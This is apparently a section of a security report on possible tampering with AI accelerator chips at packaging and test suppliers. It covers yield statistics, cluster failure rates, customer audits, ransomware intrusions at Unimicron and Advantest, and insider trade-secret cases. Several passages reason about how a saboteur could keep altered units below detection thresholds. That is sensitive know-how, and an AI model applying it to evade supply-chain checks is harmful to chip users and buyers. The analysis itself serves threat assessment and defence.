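A lot of 25 wafers with 15 packages each contains 375 packages. At a 98% yield, about 7.5 should fail, with a standard deviation of 2.7 if failures are independent. If tampering made another 10% of the lot fail, the total would rise to about 45, and engineers would investigate. One extra failure would be within normal variation, so an attacker who altered one package per lot could lose every altered package without visibly changing the yield.

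Yield is therefore good at exposing clumsy mass tampering, but nearly useless against a few altered units or any change that passes final test.

It is also less useful early in a product's life, when engineers expect problems. Blackwell had a design fault that reduced yield, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia fixed it by redesigning the GPU's top metal layers and bumps. Epoch AI dates the fix, a mask change, to late 2024. The fault was an accident, but it shows that companies will trace a costly fault to its cause. A mask change also gives a dishonest employee an opportunity, because factory staff expect the new mask to differ from the old one.

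### Failures in use and customer audits

A sabotaged chip that fails after delivery adds to the ordinary failures of a large cluster. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports that faulty GPUs interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s 148 times, or almost three times a day. If 50 sabotaged GPUs in a similar cluster had failed evenly over the same period, they would have added about one failure a day. If 1,000 had failed, they would have added more than 18 a day, which the operator could hardly miss.

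Failure analysts look for what the broken parts have in common, such as a lot, a week of production or a place in the layout where the damage recurs. Making the same change to every chip gives them a clear pattern, while varying the edits from chip to chip does not. Even with varied edits, 50 unusual failures at one customer might look suspicious if all its other chips worked normally. Detection depends on the customer returning the parts and somebody opening enough of them.

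Customer audits are best at catching changes to items shared by many chips. An auditor can compare the test program in use with the approved version, or ask for a mask to be checked against the design. Audits a few times a year are unlikely to reveal an ion-beam edit to one interposer. To find one, an auditor would have to compare the laboratory's machine logs with its approved jobs, which ordinary supplier audits may not include.

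### Intrusions at packaging and test suppliers

Unimicron, one of the main substrate makers, suffered a ransomware attack on 30 January 2025, disclosed it two days later and expected little effect on its operations. Kovacs reports in *Circuit Board Maker Unimicron Targeted in Ransomware Attack* that a group called Sarcoma then claimed to have 377 gigabytes of Unimicron's files, posted screenshots of some documents and threatened to publish the rest. The attack hit a subsidiary in Shenzhen, China, according to the news site teiss, and Unimicron had not confirmed any theft of data. It isn't public whether the files included layouts for GPU substrates. If they did, a thief could learn which wires matter, but would still need a way to change the instructions at the factory that makes the substrates.

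An attack on Advantest, the leading maker of chip-testing machines, could in principle have had wider consequences, because its customers include many of the companies that test advanced chips. Advantest (2026) said in February that an intruder might have entered parts of its network and deployed ransomware. In March, Advantest's *IT System Incident Update* (2026) reported that the attack had affected a limited part of its systems and that production and shipping continued. Investigators saw no sign that the intruder was still present, but hadn't yet determined what data the intruder might have taken. Advantest did not report any change to its testers or their software. If an intruder did alter that software, the same altered version could reach several test contractors through Advantest.

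State-backed groups have also tried to get into chip companies' computers unnoticed. *Phish and Chips*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes three Chinese state-sponsored groups that targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as a graduate student looking for work and emailed recruiters at manufacturing, packaging and testing companies from hijacked university accounts. One application was for a job as a bumping engineer, who makes the solder bumps on chips. The attached files installed software that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Proofpoint estimates that the groups targeted 15 to 20 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware. It doesn't name the organisations or say that any attempt reached a production line, and it considers espionage the most likely motive.

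In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry virus spread from a newly installed tool to production machines at TSMC and stopped several fabs. This is stronger evidence of access to production than a breach of office computers would be, but there is no sign that the virus altered any chips.

ASE, SPIL and King Yuan have made no comparable public disclosure, and it is unclear whether anyone has broken into Amkor or Ibiden. The lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that no one has broken in, because a spy can copy files without stopping production and may never be noticed.

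### Theft by insiders

The best-documented insider cases involve TSMC. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports that Chen used contacts among former colleagues to photograph and copy trade secrets so that Tokyo Electron could win business from TSMC. The court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million) but found no sign that it had organised the theft. Three TSMC employees received sentences of two to six years, and the ruling can be appealed (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

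In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential technologies for use in China, according to TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China*. Tom's Hardware adds that the manager allegedly took the documents home and drafted a plan to recruit workers from Taiwan's chip industry. Tsai and Chen, in *Ex-SK Hynix employee charged in South Korea for leaking chip tech*, report that South Korea charged a former employee of SK Hynix's Chinese division who allegedly leaked packaging techniques while trying to join Huawei's chip subsidiary.

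These cases show that trusted employees can get valuable information out of well-guarded companies, and that money or career prospects can be enough to motivate them. A foreign government could recruit the same sort of person to tamper with chips. But to copy a document, an insider only needs to be able to read it. To tamper with a chip, the insider has to change a physical part or a controlled file, get the result through every later check, and keep it hidden for as long as the chip is useful to the attacker. None of the thefts required those steps. Ransomware is even less like tampering, because it only works if the victim notices it.

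### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of tampering with an AI chip during packaging, substrate manufacture or final test. Bloomberg's unproven "Big Hack" reports are about server motherboards.

The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence against crude mass tampering, because factories watch their yields closely, operators return broken GPUs, and independent firms take the products apart. It is much weaker evidence against tampering with a few dozen units, because hardly anyone opens enough packages to find an altered one. A company that did find one might record it as a defect, or keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation.
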